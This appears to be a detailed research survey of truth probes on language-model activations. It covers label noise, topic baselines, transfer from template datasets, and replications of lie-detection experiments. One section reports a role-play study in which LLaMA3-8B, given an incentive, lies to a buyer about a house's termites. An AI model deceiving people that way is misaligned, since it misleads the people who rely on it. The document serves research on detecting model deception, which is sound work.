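Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations and fitted a new direction to the sentences about cities. This direction still separated true from false sentences about cities, but it failed on other topics. They infer that individual topics have their own features that correlate with truth. A probe can therefore score near-perfectly on held-out sentences about cities without using t_G or t_P, the directions that carry over to other topics.

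### Why a faultless probe can score 78%

A template dataset of easy, carefully checked facts has few wrong labels and few facts the model never learned, so a probe that detects truth should score close to 100% on it. Varied datasets have more wrong labels and more unlearned facts.

Let a be the share of statements whose real truth value the probe gets right, and ε the share of wrong labels. The probe appears correct when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated,

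measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε.

A perfect probe (a = 1) therefore scores 1 − ε.

For common_claim, ε is hard to estimate, even though Marks and Tegmark kept only statements whose labels two workers agreed on. If each worker independently got 10% of the labels wrong, both would be wrong on only about 1.2% of these statements, and label errors would hardly matter. But both workers had the same advice about absurd-sounding statements, so they would often have made the same mistakes.

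Levinstein and Herrmann point out that such labeling errors can also cause a probe that detects what is commonly believed to score higher than one that detects truth. One of their examples, from the scientific facts in True-False, is the statement that humans have five senses, which appears in many textbooks but is not clearly true.

Facts that the model never learned lower the ceiling too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of Bissau, a city that a model may never have met in training. Suppose the model has learned a share k of the facts in a balanced dataset, and the probe is right about all of those and does no better than guessing on the rest. Then

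a = k + (1 − k)/2.

An invented dataset has 1,000 statements, with k = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. The probe correctly classifies the 700 statements whose facts the model has learned and half of the other 300, for a total of 850. Wrong labels make 85 of these count as errors and 15 of the probe's 150 real errors count as correct. The measured accuracy is therefore (850 − 85 + 15)/1,000, or 78%, even though the probe extracted everything the model had learned.

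Substituting one formula into the other gives a compact version:

measured accuracy = 1/2 + k(1 − 2ε)/2.

Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between probes. With ε = 0.1, two probes whose real accuracies differ by 10 points will appear to differ by only 8.

The guessing assumption is a simplification. A probe may do better than guessing on unfamiliar facts if the wording hints at the answer, as with Genichi Kawakami's given name. It may do worse if the false version sounds more plausible.

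AUROC can have the same problem. If the probe scored every unfamiliar statement above the familiar false statements and below the familiar true ones, only comparisons between two unfamiliar statements would be left to chance. AUROC would then be 1 − (1 − k)²/2, or about 0.96 with k = 0.7 and correct labels. But if the probe gave each unfamiliar statement a confident score in a random direction, AUROC would be 0.85, the same as accuracy.

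Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model can have learned. Existing probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence. A probe with only two possible outputs can't label them as anything else, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe with a third class, "neither".

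### Mixed topics and a single scale

The third source of low scores is the term μᵢ in Bürger and colleagues' model. A probe's score for a statement includes θ·μᵢ, a baseline that depends on the topic and sentence pattern. In a dataset with one template, every statement has the same baseline, so it can make the threshold wrong, as it did for the 200 or so misclassified cities, but it cannot change the statements' ranking. In a dataset with many topics, the baselines differ and change the ranking.

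In an invented case with two topics, the true and false statements about rivers score 1 and −1, and those about painters score 4 and 2. Within each topic, true statements outscore false ones, so AUROC is 1. Pooling the topics lowers AUROC to 0.75, because a false statement about a painter (2) outscores a true statement about a river (1). No single threshold classifies more than 75% of the pooled statements correctly.

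Centring helped when a whole dataset shifted together, but here it makes the problem worse. After subtracting the overall mean of 1.5, the probe labels every statement about painters true and every statement about rivers false, so its accuracy is 50%. Subtracting each topic's mean would bring accuracy back to 100%, but that requires knowing which statements share a topic. Counterfact's statements can be grouped by relation, but Common_claim has no topic labels, and many of its statements may be the only one of their kind.

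Adding topics makes this problem worse. With two equally large topics, the two statements in a true–false pair share a topic half the time, but with 34 topics they do so only about 3% of the time, so nearly all of the AUROC depends on comparisons between topics.

Different baselines across topics are a flaw in the direction if it is meant to serve as a lie detector that judges single statements on unknown topics, because a better direction would give every topic the same baseline. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the model represents truth along a consistent direction, since true statements score above false ones within every topic. Bürger and colleagues found that t_G and t_P together account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so even a small overlap with the other 90% can make a direction's baselines differ.

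### What high and low scores support

A high score on held-out sentences from one template shows that some linear feature of the activations tracks the label in sentences of that kind. That feature could still be probability, association or something specific to the topic. A high score on negated sentences about a new topic is much stronger evidence that the probe tracks truth, because a probe that relied only on probability or association would reverse the labels of those sentences.

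A probe that tracks common belief could pass even that test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies probes fitted where the true answer and the prescribed answer coincide, concludes that finding out what a probe measures requires test cases in which the properties it might be measuring disagree. Separating truth from common belief would require true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept. Neither Marks and Tegmark's template datasets nor common_claim can supply them.

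Low scores on templates are easier to interpret. The labels are sound and the model probably knows the facts, so if a probe trained on one template has a low AUROC on another, its direction does not generalize to the second. The model may still have a truth direction that a probe trained on both templates would find.

A high score on varied statements is impressive in that the probe has had to cope with bad labels, missing facts and mixed topics. It rules out explanations that depend on a single sentence pattern, but the probe could still be tracking probability instead of truth, since GPT-2 XL usually gave the true objects in counterfact's source data a higher probability than the false ones.

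A low score on varied statements supports very little until there is something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points: a floor, which is the score that simple inputs such as the wording alone would allow, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible given everything in the input. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

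Garg tested this on small models trained to combine the results of several studies, where both reference points can be calculated exactly. When the new data contained less information, the probe's score (the share of variance it could predict) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the gap that the probe covered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score was not evidence of a worse representation.

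In the invented dataset with a ceiling of 78%, a probe that scored 70% would cover 20 of the 28 points above guessing, or 71%. The ceiling of a real varied dataset is unknown, and an in-domain probe only estimates it. The estimate can be too high if the probe uses cues peculiar to the dataset, or too low if the probe has too little training data. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, for instance, Bao and colleagues found that in-domain probes generally had a lower AUROC than probes trained on simple factual statements. An in-domain probe can also learn to ignore differences between topics that were absent from a transferred probe's training data, so even a large gap between the two probes may come from these baseline differences rather than from a different truth direction.

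## Probes trained on templates and tested on varied statements

Four studies provide most of the direct evidence on whether probes trained on template sentences work on other text, and all four report considerable success. But their best-known results are averages over many test sets or scores on other template datasets, so such a probe's performance on common_claim is harder to find.

### Training on cities and numbers

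Marks and Tegmark fitted logistic regression, mass-mean and contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes to LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. CCS needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as a sentence and its negation, and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. They used five training sets: cities, cities plus its negations, larger_than, larger_than plus smaller_than, and the non-factual control set "likely". They tested the probes on all their datasets, including the three uncurated ones.

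The most impressive transfer was from number comparisons to statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained only on the comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly, whichever training method was used. To check how much of this the wording could explain, Garg later trained a text-only classifier on the same comparisons. It got 49% of the Spanish statements right, while the mass-mean probe got 97% right in both the 13B and 70B models. Sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" contain no information about Spanish vocabulary, so the probe must have relied on something the model had computed.

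Accuracy was much lower when probes were trained on larger_than alone and tested on smaller_than. The mass-mean probe got 7% in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. Garg's text-only classifier got 0%, because changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses every label, so a rule learned from the two numbers alone is always wrong. The 13B probe came close to following such a rule. The 70B probe did not, but it was barely better than guessing.

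All of these results are for transfer between template datasets. Marks and Tegmark show the accuracies for companies, common_claim and counterfact in heat maps, one for each model size, but they mostly discuss averages and a few template datasets. Their clearest remark about the uncurated sets concerns a plot based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The first direction found from the cities statements in LLaMA-2-13B also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including uncurated ones. This is encouraging because the method did not use truth labels, but a separation visible in a plot can still leave many statements on the wrong side.

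### What an average can hide

In an earlier version of the study, which used the original LLaMA-13B, probes trained on cities and its negations averaged 73% accuracy with logistic regression, 84% with CCS and 86% with the mass-mean method. These averages are a poor measure of accuracy on varied statements. In the final version, eight of the eleven true/false datasets are templates that Marks and Tegmark wrote. A probe that scored 95% on those eight and 65% on the three uncurated sets would average 87%, the same as a probe that scored 87% on all eleven.

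An average can even rise while the scores on varied statements fall. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposite statements to the training data improved generalization overall. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, one of the two wrote that in the 13B model, training on negated statements mostly helped with other negated statements and usually made transfer to affirmative datasets slightly worse. For example, a probe trained on cities alone transferred better to the affirmative Spanish sentences than one trained on cities and its negations. The statements in companies and counterfact are also affirmative, so adding negated statements could lower the scores on both.

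Marks and Tegmark also found that probes generalize better in larger models. They suggest that small models mostly represent surface features, while larger ones also represent more abstract properties. In LLaMA-2-7B, the number comparisons cluster by features such as whether they contain the word "eighty". If they are right, transfer to varied statements should also be easier in larger models. But a larger model has also learned more facts, which would raise a probe's accuracy on counterfact even if the probe's direction were no better. The extra knowledge would also help a probe trained on counterfact itself, so a smaller gap in accuracy between the two probes would be better evidence for their explanation than a higher score for the transferred probe.

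### Where the 94% comes from

Bürger and colleagues designed a probe called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) to handle negation. It first learns the general truth direction t_G from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, then a second direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. A small logistic regression combines a new statement's scores along the two directions to classify it as true or false. Because scores along t_G shrink as statements get longer, TTPD multiplies them by the square root of the number of tokens.

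They compared TTPD with the other three types of probe on LLaMA3-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent where they report it in the text. The number after "±" is the standard deviation over repeated training runs on different random samples of the data.

| Test statements | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 92.2 ± 0.4 |
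| larger_than | 98 ± 1 | 90 ± 15 | | |
| smaller_than | 99 ± 1 | 92 ± 11 | | |
| "And" and "or" statements | 75.1 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | |
| Clear lies and honest replies in role-play | 93.8 ± 1.5 | 79 ± 8 | 73 ± 12 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |

The study's headline figure of 94% refers to the first and last rows, neither of which includes common_claim or counterfact. Bürger and colleagues tested both datasets and chart the scores, but in the text they say only that TTPD and logistic regression perform "similarly well" there, which would also be true if both probes did badly. The comparison includes only transferred probes, with no in-domain probe to show what accuracy was achievable. They describe these statements as close in form to the training data, which is fair, since even common_claim consists of single declarative sentences.

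TTPD's small spread of ±0.2 means that retraining it on another sample of the same statements hardly changes the result. The spread doesn't measure how much the result would change with a new kind of statement, and the drop of almost 19 points on "and" and "or" statements suggests that the result could change a lot.

TTPD's 75% on these compound sentences is no better than the score of a probe that checked only the first part of each sentence. In the "and" datasets, such a probe would get about 79%. In most of the "or" datasets, a true statement offers one correct option and one wrong one, and a false statement offers two wrong ones. The probe would therefore get all the false statements and half of the true ones right, or 75%. Part of TTPD's problem may be its threshold, which it learned from shorter statements.

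The German statements were an easier test because only the language changed. Bürger and colleagues conclude that t_G generalizes to them, although all the training statements were in English.

#### Wrong labels in a clean dataset

Bürger and colleagues sorted TTPD's errors into two kinds. On the cities topic, the direction separated true from false statements, but the threshold was wrong. On the inventors topic, the direction itself failed to separate them. One of their inventors examples is "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", which the dataset labels true. Sundback emigrated from Sweden to the United States in 1905 and lived there for the rest of his life, so the label is wrong and a probe that classified the statement as false was right. Bürger and colleagues describe the inventors statements as simple and unambiguous, so wrong labels also occur outside the uncurated sets.

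#### Clear lies and ambiguous ones

The role-play test is the least like a template of these tests. Bürger and colleagues took 26 scenarios from earlier work, each with one version that gives the model a reason to lie and one that doesn't. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites. LLaMA3-8B wrote four replies to each version, and one of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand.

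| Reply | Number | TTPD accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly honest | 55 | 97 ± 3% | 91 ± 6% |
| Clearly a lie | 49 | 91 ± 4% | 57 ± 26% |
| Honest but ambiguous | 23 | 85 ± 2% | 73 ± 16% |
| A lie but ambiguous | 18 | 59 ± 3% | 68 ± 16% |
| Impossible to classify, or off topic | 63 | | |

The 94% covers only the 104 clear replies, half of the total. TTPD's accuracy works out at about 74% on the 41 ambiguous replies and about 88% on all 145 labelled ones. In one ambiguous lie, the estate agent admits to "a minor issue with termites about a year ago". The probe, the model and the scenarios are the same throughout, so the difference is a small example of how much a score can depend on leaving out unclear cases. These results don't show whether the probe fails on half-lies or "lie" is a poor label for them.

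In these scenarios, the model usually lied when it had an incentive to and usually told the truth otherwise, so a probe could have detected the incentive instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues checked the six replies in which the model had an incentive to lie but answered honestly. TTPD classified 82 ± 5% of these as honest and the mass-mean probe 100%, which counts against the incentive explanation, although the sample is very small.

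On clear lies, TTPD scored 94% and logistic regression 79%, but TTPD beat the much simpler mass-mean probe by only about three points. On the role-play replies, lies and honest answers separated almost perfectly along t_G (AUROC about 1.00) but less well along the logistic-regression direction (0.86).

### Recovered accuracy

*How well do truth probes generalise?* makes the missing comparison by training about 1,400 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and testing each probe on all 18 datasets. Five of the datasets are Marks and Tegmark's templates. The rest are questions paired with answers, on topics from film reviews to school science.

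To set the standard for a dataset, the author trained probes on that dataset with every method at every layer, chose the one with the best accuracy on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. A transferred probe's recovered accuracy is then

transferred accuracy / accuracy of the best in-domain probe,

with a cap at 100%. Among probes that read layer 13 or later, 36% recovered more than 80% on average. The best probe recovered 92.8%. It was a mass-mean probe at layer 21, trained on a dataset for sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, not on a template dataset.

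This measure adjusts for differences in difficulty between datasets, but it also counts accuracy that a probe could get by guessing. Suppose the best in-domain probe gets 100% on a dataset with two equally common labels, and a transferred probe gets 80%. The transferred probe recovers 80% of the in-domain accuracy and 60% of the in-domain probe's improvement over guessing. If the in-domain probe gets only 65% on another such dataset, guessing recovers 77% of its accuracy. A transferred probe with 52% accuracy recovers 80%, as in the first case, but it achieves only 13% of the improvement over guessing and is close to useless.

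When a commenter raised a version of this objection, the author replied that the in-domain accuracies had "seemed sensible", but the post gives only one of them, 99.3% for cities joined with "and". Without the others, readers can't convert the 92.8% into a share of the accuracy above guessing. The measure is strict in one respect, because it compares each probe with the best of about 80 in-domain candidates.

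The scoring is also more lenient than in the other studies. For most datasets, a probe counted as correct if it scored the right answer to a question above a wrong answer to the same question. This comparison needs no threshold and cancels each topic's baseline score, two advantages that a lie detector judging single statements would not have.

#### What the question-answer prompts add

The questions broaden the test considerably, since a probe trained on city locations must now identify whether a review is positive or which answer to a science question is correct. This variety differs from common_claim's because each question still sits inside a fixed prompt. One group of prompts presents a passage with two choices and then asserts one of them. Another gives a question and an answer, then adds "The probability of the answer being plausible is". Some tasks depend only on whether an answer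 matches the passage above it, not on facts about the world. None of the 18 datasets is common_claim, counterfact or companies.

The prompts seem to affect how well probes transfer between datasets. When the author grouped datasets by how well probes transferred between them, the groups matched the three papers that the datasets came from, and each paper had its own prompt style. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that telling a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe learns, and can improve transfer to factual statements. A prompt about plausibility may have a similar effect, so some of the differences between the datasets may come from the prompts rather than the statements.

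The template datasets did poorly as training data, except for the city statements joined with "and", which were the best training set of all 18. Neither the post's author nor the commenter from Marks and Tegmark's study had a good explanation for this exception. The datasets with the plausibility prompt transferred better to other datasets than most templates did, but probes trained on other datasets did worse on them than on templates. A probe therefore looks better when tested on templates than when tested on those questions.

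The author also tested the probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting but false answers, and concluded that 94.6% of the probes with more than 80% recovered accuracy tracked more than the likelihood of the text. Many of them still did worse than prompting the model for its judgement.

### From simple statements to exam questions

Bao and colleagues saw no successful transfer to negated statements in Llama-2-7B. In that model, true and false statements separated clearly at some layer only for the Spanish translations, and hardly at all for the other topics. A probe trained on that model and tested on varied statements would have little separation to detect, however good the labels were.

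For their other tests, Bao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and trained probes on all the affirmative and negated statements from Bürger and colleagues' six topics. All four types of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on "and" and "or" statements, and did clearly better on "and" statements in three of the topics. However, an AUROC above 0.5 only means better than chance, and the training data already contained every fact in the test statements, so only the sentence structure was new.

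Bao and colleagues also tested the probes on question answering, which is harder. They took 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 exam subjects and paired each question with a right and a wrong answer. They also had the model answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, 20 times each. The probes did better than guessing on both. Accuracy generally improved when the prompt included a few worked examples, and on MMLU it barely changed when three of the five examples were wrong. So the probes responded to the last answer in the prompt rather than to the general truthfulness of the text before it.

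Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's trivia answers. Before filtering, 55.29% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of all answers, and 64.06% of those it accepted were correct. The paper presents this as a practical success, and it is an improvement, but the probe still accepted most of the wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, about 553 are right and 447 are wrong. The probe accepts about 514 of the right ones, or 93%, and 289 of the wrong ones, or nearly two thirds. It classifies about 67% of answers correctly, compared with 55% for accepting everything. A stricter threshold would reject more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

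An in-domain probe for the same trivia answers would help show whether 67% is good, but Bao and colleagues trained in-domain probes only on MMLU. Those probes generally did worse than the transferred ones, so an in-domain score is not necessarily the upper bound that Marks and Tegmark describe. They were trained on only about 4,000 question–answer pairs, which may be too few. Comparing a transferred probe with an in-domain probe is therefore more informative than raw accuracy only if the in-domain probe is good.

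#### Ambiguity is not the only obstacle

Poulis and colleagues think it is unclear why Bao and colleagues' probes did worse on the questions than on the logical variants. The questions cover more subjects, some may be ambiguous, and many take more steps to answer. To isolate the effect of extra steps, they kept to facts about cities and made the statements harder to check, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". This statement is unambiguous and uses the same kind of knowledge as the original cities dataset, but transfer still got much worse with a few extra steps. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall facts, and that they fail when it has to compute and store intermediate results.

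Poor transfer to a varied dataset is therefore not always due to its labels or wording. This matters less for common_claim than for exam questions, because few common_claim statements require counting.

The choice of layer can also change the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues' probes for cities were nearly perfect on held-out sentences from layer 4 onwards. But they ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards between layers 4 and 10, and got them right only in the middle layers. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used in the closely related LLaMA3-8B, the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions each accounted for roughly a third of the truth-related variance. In deeper layers, the general direction dominated. A transfer score from a single layer may therefore understate how well a probe could transfer at another layer, especially if researchers picked the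 layer for how well it separates simple statements.

None of these studies tested a model larger than Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. Transfer improved with model size or capability in experiments by Marks and Tegmark and by Bao and colleagues. Extrapolating from those results, today's models may well do better.

### Interventions on Spanish words

Only Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the direction that transfers. In the earlier version of their study, they took a mass-mean direction from the cities dataset and its negations and subtracted it from LLaMA-13B's activations over true statements about Spanish words. The model's average answer went from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 89%. Shifting the activations over other statements in the prompt had no effect, so the direction does not simply push the model towards one answer.

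The causal results are also evidence of transfer, because the direction came from cities and the statements were about Spanish. But every statement in these experiments came from sp_en_trans, one of the cleanest template datasets. The causal results and the high classification accuracies on that dataset do not establish that the same direction affects the model's answers about statements in common_claim or counterfact.

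Doubtful labels would make this experiment harder to run on common_claim. The intervention is supposed to change a model's answer from FALSE to TRUE, so the model has to answer FALSE to begin with. If a statement is labeled false but the label is doubtful, the model may already answer TRUE. Researchers would first have to select the statements on which the model's answer matches the label, and that would remove many of the cases that make the dataset difficult.

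## Harder false statements and statements the model wrote itself

A lie detector for a language model would have to judge sentences the model writes, and few of those look like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Azaria and Mitchell claimed that their probe worked on sentences the model wrote as well as on statements it only read. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiments, then made the test harder by using more plausible false statements and the model's own answers to trivia questions. Accuracy fell by about nine points on the plausible false statements and was close to chance on the trivia answers.

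### Repeating the 2023 experiment

Azaria and Mitchell's probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers that takes as input the activation at a statement's last token. They trained it on activations from Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, two Meta models with about seven billion parameters each, and tested five of the 32 layers. Servedio and colleagues trained 20 probes for each layer, because training a neural network gives a slightly different result each time.

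Layer 16 of Llama 2-7b gave the best average accuracy on held-out template topics, 83% in both the original and the repeat. OPT's best layer reached 71%. Asking a language model to label the statements "True" or "False" after a few examples gave only 54%, as did a probe on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller Google model. The higher scores therefore depended on something the larger models had computed but this prompt did not elicit.

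Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT a true statement from outside their dataset and had it write the next sentence. After three people checked the results, 245 factual statements remained. The last-layer probe classified 62% of them correctly, with an AUROC of 0.76. Its best threshold was about 0.87 instead of 0.5, so it must have given many false sentences fairly high scores. Tuning the threshold on some of these sentences raised accuracy on the others to 71%. A repeat of the test gave similar figures (64%, 0.77 and, with a tuned threshold, 73%).

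It is tempting to compare the 62% with the 83%, but they come from different models and different layers. On held-out template topics, the probe on OPT's last layer had scored only 64%, so the move to OPT's own sentences cost it less than three points. At layer 20, which was OPT's best layer for templates, accuracy fell much further, from 71% to 60%. A researcher who chose the layer by its template score would have chosen badly for model-written text. (With 245 statements, each of these accuracies has a margin of error of about six points.)

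### Choosing false statements by perplexity

Servedio and colleagues thought that True-False was too easy in some ways and unfair in others. Random swaps produce statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would rarely write. Some properties, such as an element's standard state (solid, liquid or gas), have very few possible values. The dataset also doesn't account for whether the model knows the fact.

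Their replacement uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a sentence is to the model. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity of a sentence of n tokens is

PP = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

They made each pair of statements as follows:

1. Take a true statement from the table, such as "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", and make a false candidate with every other symbol in the table.
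2. Have the model under test compute the perplexity of the true statement and of every candidate.
3. Drop the fact if the true statement is not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, on the assumption that the model does not know it.
4. Keep only the false candidates whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true statement.
5. Draw one of these at random, with a preference for low perplexity.

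For the draw, they rescale perplexity to a number x that is 0 for the lowest perplexity in the full list and 1 for the highest. Each remaining candidate gets the weight e⁻ˣ. They then limit the draw to the ten candidates with the largest weights, and among those to the smallest group that holds 90% of the probability.

Suppose that perplexities for one fact run from 16 to 116, the true statement has 20, and the cut-off is 22. Two false candidates fall below the cut-off, at 16 and 21. Their x values are 0 and 0.05, their weights are 1 and 0.95, and their chances of selection are 51% and 49%. The preference for low perplexity makes almost no difference here, and it can never make much, because no weight is below e⁻¹ (about 0.37). The false statements are plausible because of the cut-off in step 4.

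For tantalum, the original dataset had the false symbol Cs and the new one has Tm, which starts with the right letter. For "The crocodile has a habitat of freshwater", the original false ending was "various" and the new one is "grassland/savanna". Neither ending is clearly false, since Nile crocodiles live in rivers that run through savanna. Making statements meant to be false more plausible also makes it more likely that some of them are true.

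Step 3 is a rough test of knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell had already found that the probability a model gives a sentence depends on the sentence's truth, its length and how common its words are. Perplexity averages over tokens, which corrects for length but not for word frequency. Servedio and colleagues also acknowledge evidence that models often give similar perplexity to sentences that were in their training data and sentences that were not. The filter probably keeps some facts the model never learned and removes some it did learn.

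### Animals lose the most

The table shows probe accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b for the five topics that both versions cover. Each score comes from a probe trained on other topics. The first column of scores comes from the repeat of the original experiment.

| Held-out topic | Original training and test data | Original training data, refined test data | Refined training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
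| Cities | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| Elements | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Average | 83% | 74% | 77% |

Animals account for nearly half of the total drop between the first two columns. With random swaps, a probe could do well just by detecting that zebras and flying don't go together. Such associations are much less useful when the choice is between two plausible habitats. Doubtful labels like the crocodile's may also have contributed to the drop, and these scores cannot separate the two causes. The refined animals set also has only 116 statements, compared with 1,008 in the original, so the 58% could easily be off by nine points.

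The small drop for cities is harder to interpret because Servedio and colleagues left out statements of the form "X is the name of a city", which have only two possible endings. The two versions of that topic therefore differ in more than how plausible their false statements are.

Training on the refined data raised the average by only about three points at one layer, lowered it by between two and seven points at three others, and made no difference at the last. This may be partly because the refined topics contain 1,570 statements, compared with 5,472 in the original. Servedio and colleagues also noticed that the models gave certain endings a low perplexity whatever the subject. Those endings would recur in false statements, and a probe could learn those endings rather than truth.

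At layer 16, the probe trained on crude falsehoods improved on guessing by about 91% as much as the probe trained on plausible ones. Most of the drop from 83% to 74% therefore comes from harder test statements, and only a little from a mismatch between training and test data. Servedio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that the refined false statements often have lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that tracked only probability would have done poorly.

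### Ten answers to each trivia question

These statements still follow templates. To get more natural ones, Servedio and colleagues used TriviaQA questions from 14 quiz websites. They showed the model ten questions with full-sentence answers, added a new question, and sampled ten answers to it. They discarded repeated sentences and answers shorter than five tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then compared each answer with the one in TriviaQA and marked it right or wrong.

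A question was kept only if about half of its answers were right. One of the questions kept for Llama 2-7b produced the true statements "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Guinevere's husband was King Arthur", and the false statement "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". The final datasets contain 4,978 sentences from Llama 2-7b and 5,242 from OPT.

Servedio and colleagues chose questions that the model answered correctly about half the time because they assume that a model can represent the truth of a claim only if it has some knowledge of the subject. Answers that are wrong most of the time suggest that the knowledge is missing or partial. They take a mixture of right and wrong answers to mean that the model has the knowledge but tends to make things up.

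They trained the probe on answers from 13 of the websites and tested it on the fourteenth. Average accuracy was 56–59% for Llama 2-7b, depending on the layer, and 56–58% for OPT. Tuning the threshold, which had added nine points on OPT's 245 sentences, made no useful difference here.

Probes trained on True-False did about as badly. For OPT, they averaged between 54% and 58% on the trivia answers, at most three points below probes trained on trivia answers at the same layer. Servedio and colleagues conclude that the probes do not generalize well to model-generated text. But the probes trained on trivia answers could not do the task either, so the result is little evidence about transfer from templates.

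The same procedure with other questions gave even lower scores. On TruthfulQA answers, probes trained on half of the sentences correctly classified between 48% and 54% of the other half. SQuAD 2.0 is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. On answers about each of five SQuAD topics, probes trained on the other four topics scored between 40% and 56%. Probes trained on templates often did slightly better on SQuAD than these in-domain probes, which had only a few hundred training sentences.

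### Why half-right questions are so hard

A question that the model gets right half the time contributes about as many true sentences as false ones, so detecting that the question is hard doesn't help a probe tell them apart. In most question-answering tests, it would help a lot. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a TriviaQA question would be right. A probe that read the end of the question, before the model began to answer, had an AUROC of 0.76 in Mistral-7b-instruct.

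Some of that advantage may not depend on what the model knows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how a classifier could predict correctness from a question's year, subject, length or keywords, and proposes a baseline trained on those features alone, similar to Garg's floor. Balancing right and wrong answers within each question also largely controls for these features, so in this respect Servedio and colleagues' test is stricter than the usual one.

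This also tests the probe on the questions where the model is least settled. A model that has no idea which of two names is correct will be right about half the time, and the selection keeps those questions along with the ones where the model knows the answer but sometimes slips. If the model had learned 18% of the facts and the probe had to guess on the rest, a perfect probe would score only 59%, even with every label correct.

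Removing repeated sentences complicates this further. If repeats were removed before the right answers were counted, a question that the model usually answers correctly could still qualify. For example, eight right answers in two wordings and two different wrong answers would be reduced to two right and two wrong. The labels would be sound, but the model would not have been undecided on the question.

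The automatic judge is a smaller concern. Wrong labels by themselves would have to make up about 41% of the dataset to lower a perfect probe's accuracy to 59%, and GPT-4o mini was given the reference answer. The reference answers can also be wrong. One example in the prompt names Norway as the first European country to abolish capital punishment, but San Marino had done so by 1865. The way questions were selected may also concentrate the judge's mistakes. If a model always gives the same answer in slightly different words and the judge accepts half of them, the model appears to be right half the time, and the question enters the dataset with meaningless labels. Servedio and colleagues say that more human checking would have been useful.

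Some of the probe's mistakes come from comparing different questions on one scale. For three Llama sentences about South Korea's first Grand Prix, it gave 0.31 to the correct year, 2010, and 0.29 and 0.18 to two wrong years. The order is right, but all three scores are below 0.5, so the probe classified the true sentence as false. It got the order wrong for Roquefort, giving 0.85 to cow's milk and 0.79 to the correct answer, sheep's milk. There are too few published examples to tell which pattern is more common, and Servedio and colleagues report only accuracy for the trivia answers, not how often the probe ranked answers to the same question correctly.

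### Reading the answer instead of the last word

Orgad and colleagues measured something close to this and got much better results. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. One of their categories, "two competing answers", contains questions for which the model gave a right answer and a wrong answer at similar rates, much like the questions that Servedio and colleagues kept. In this category and a few others where the model showed no preference for the right answer, choosing with the probe sometimes improved accuracy on TriviaQA by 30 to 40 points.

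The activations of Mistral-7b-instruct must therefore contain usable information about at least some half-right questions. The gap between the two experiments could be due to Orgad and colleagues using a newer model, training the probe on a wide range of questions, and only needing it to rank answers to the same question.

They also read a different token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the answer's correctness depends on "Hartford", so their best probes read the last token of that word. Servedio and colleagues followed Azaria and Mitchell and read the last token of the whole sentence. The table shows how the choice of token affects AUROC on TriviaQA. The last row uses no probe, only the lowest score the model gave to any token of the answer.

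| What the method reads | Mistral-7b-instruct | Llama 3-8b-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Output scores for the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The choice of token mattered a lot in one model and little in the other. It would matter less for sentences that end with the answer, such as "Guinevere was married to Arthur", than for sentences that start with it.

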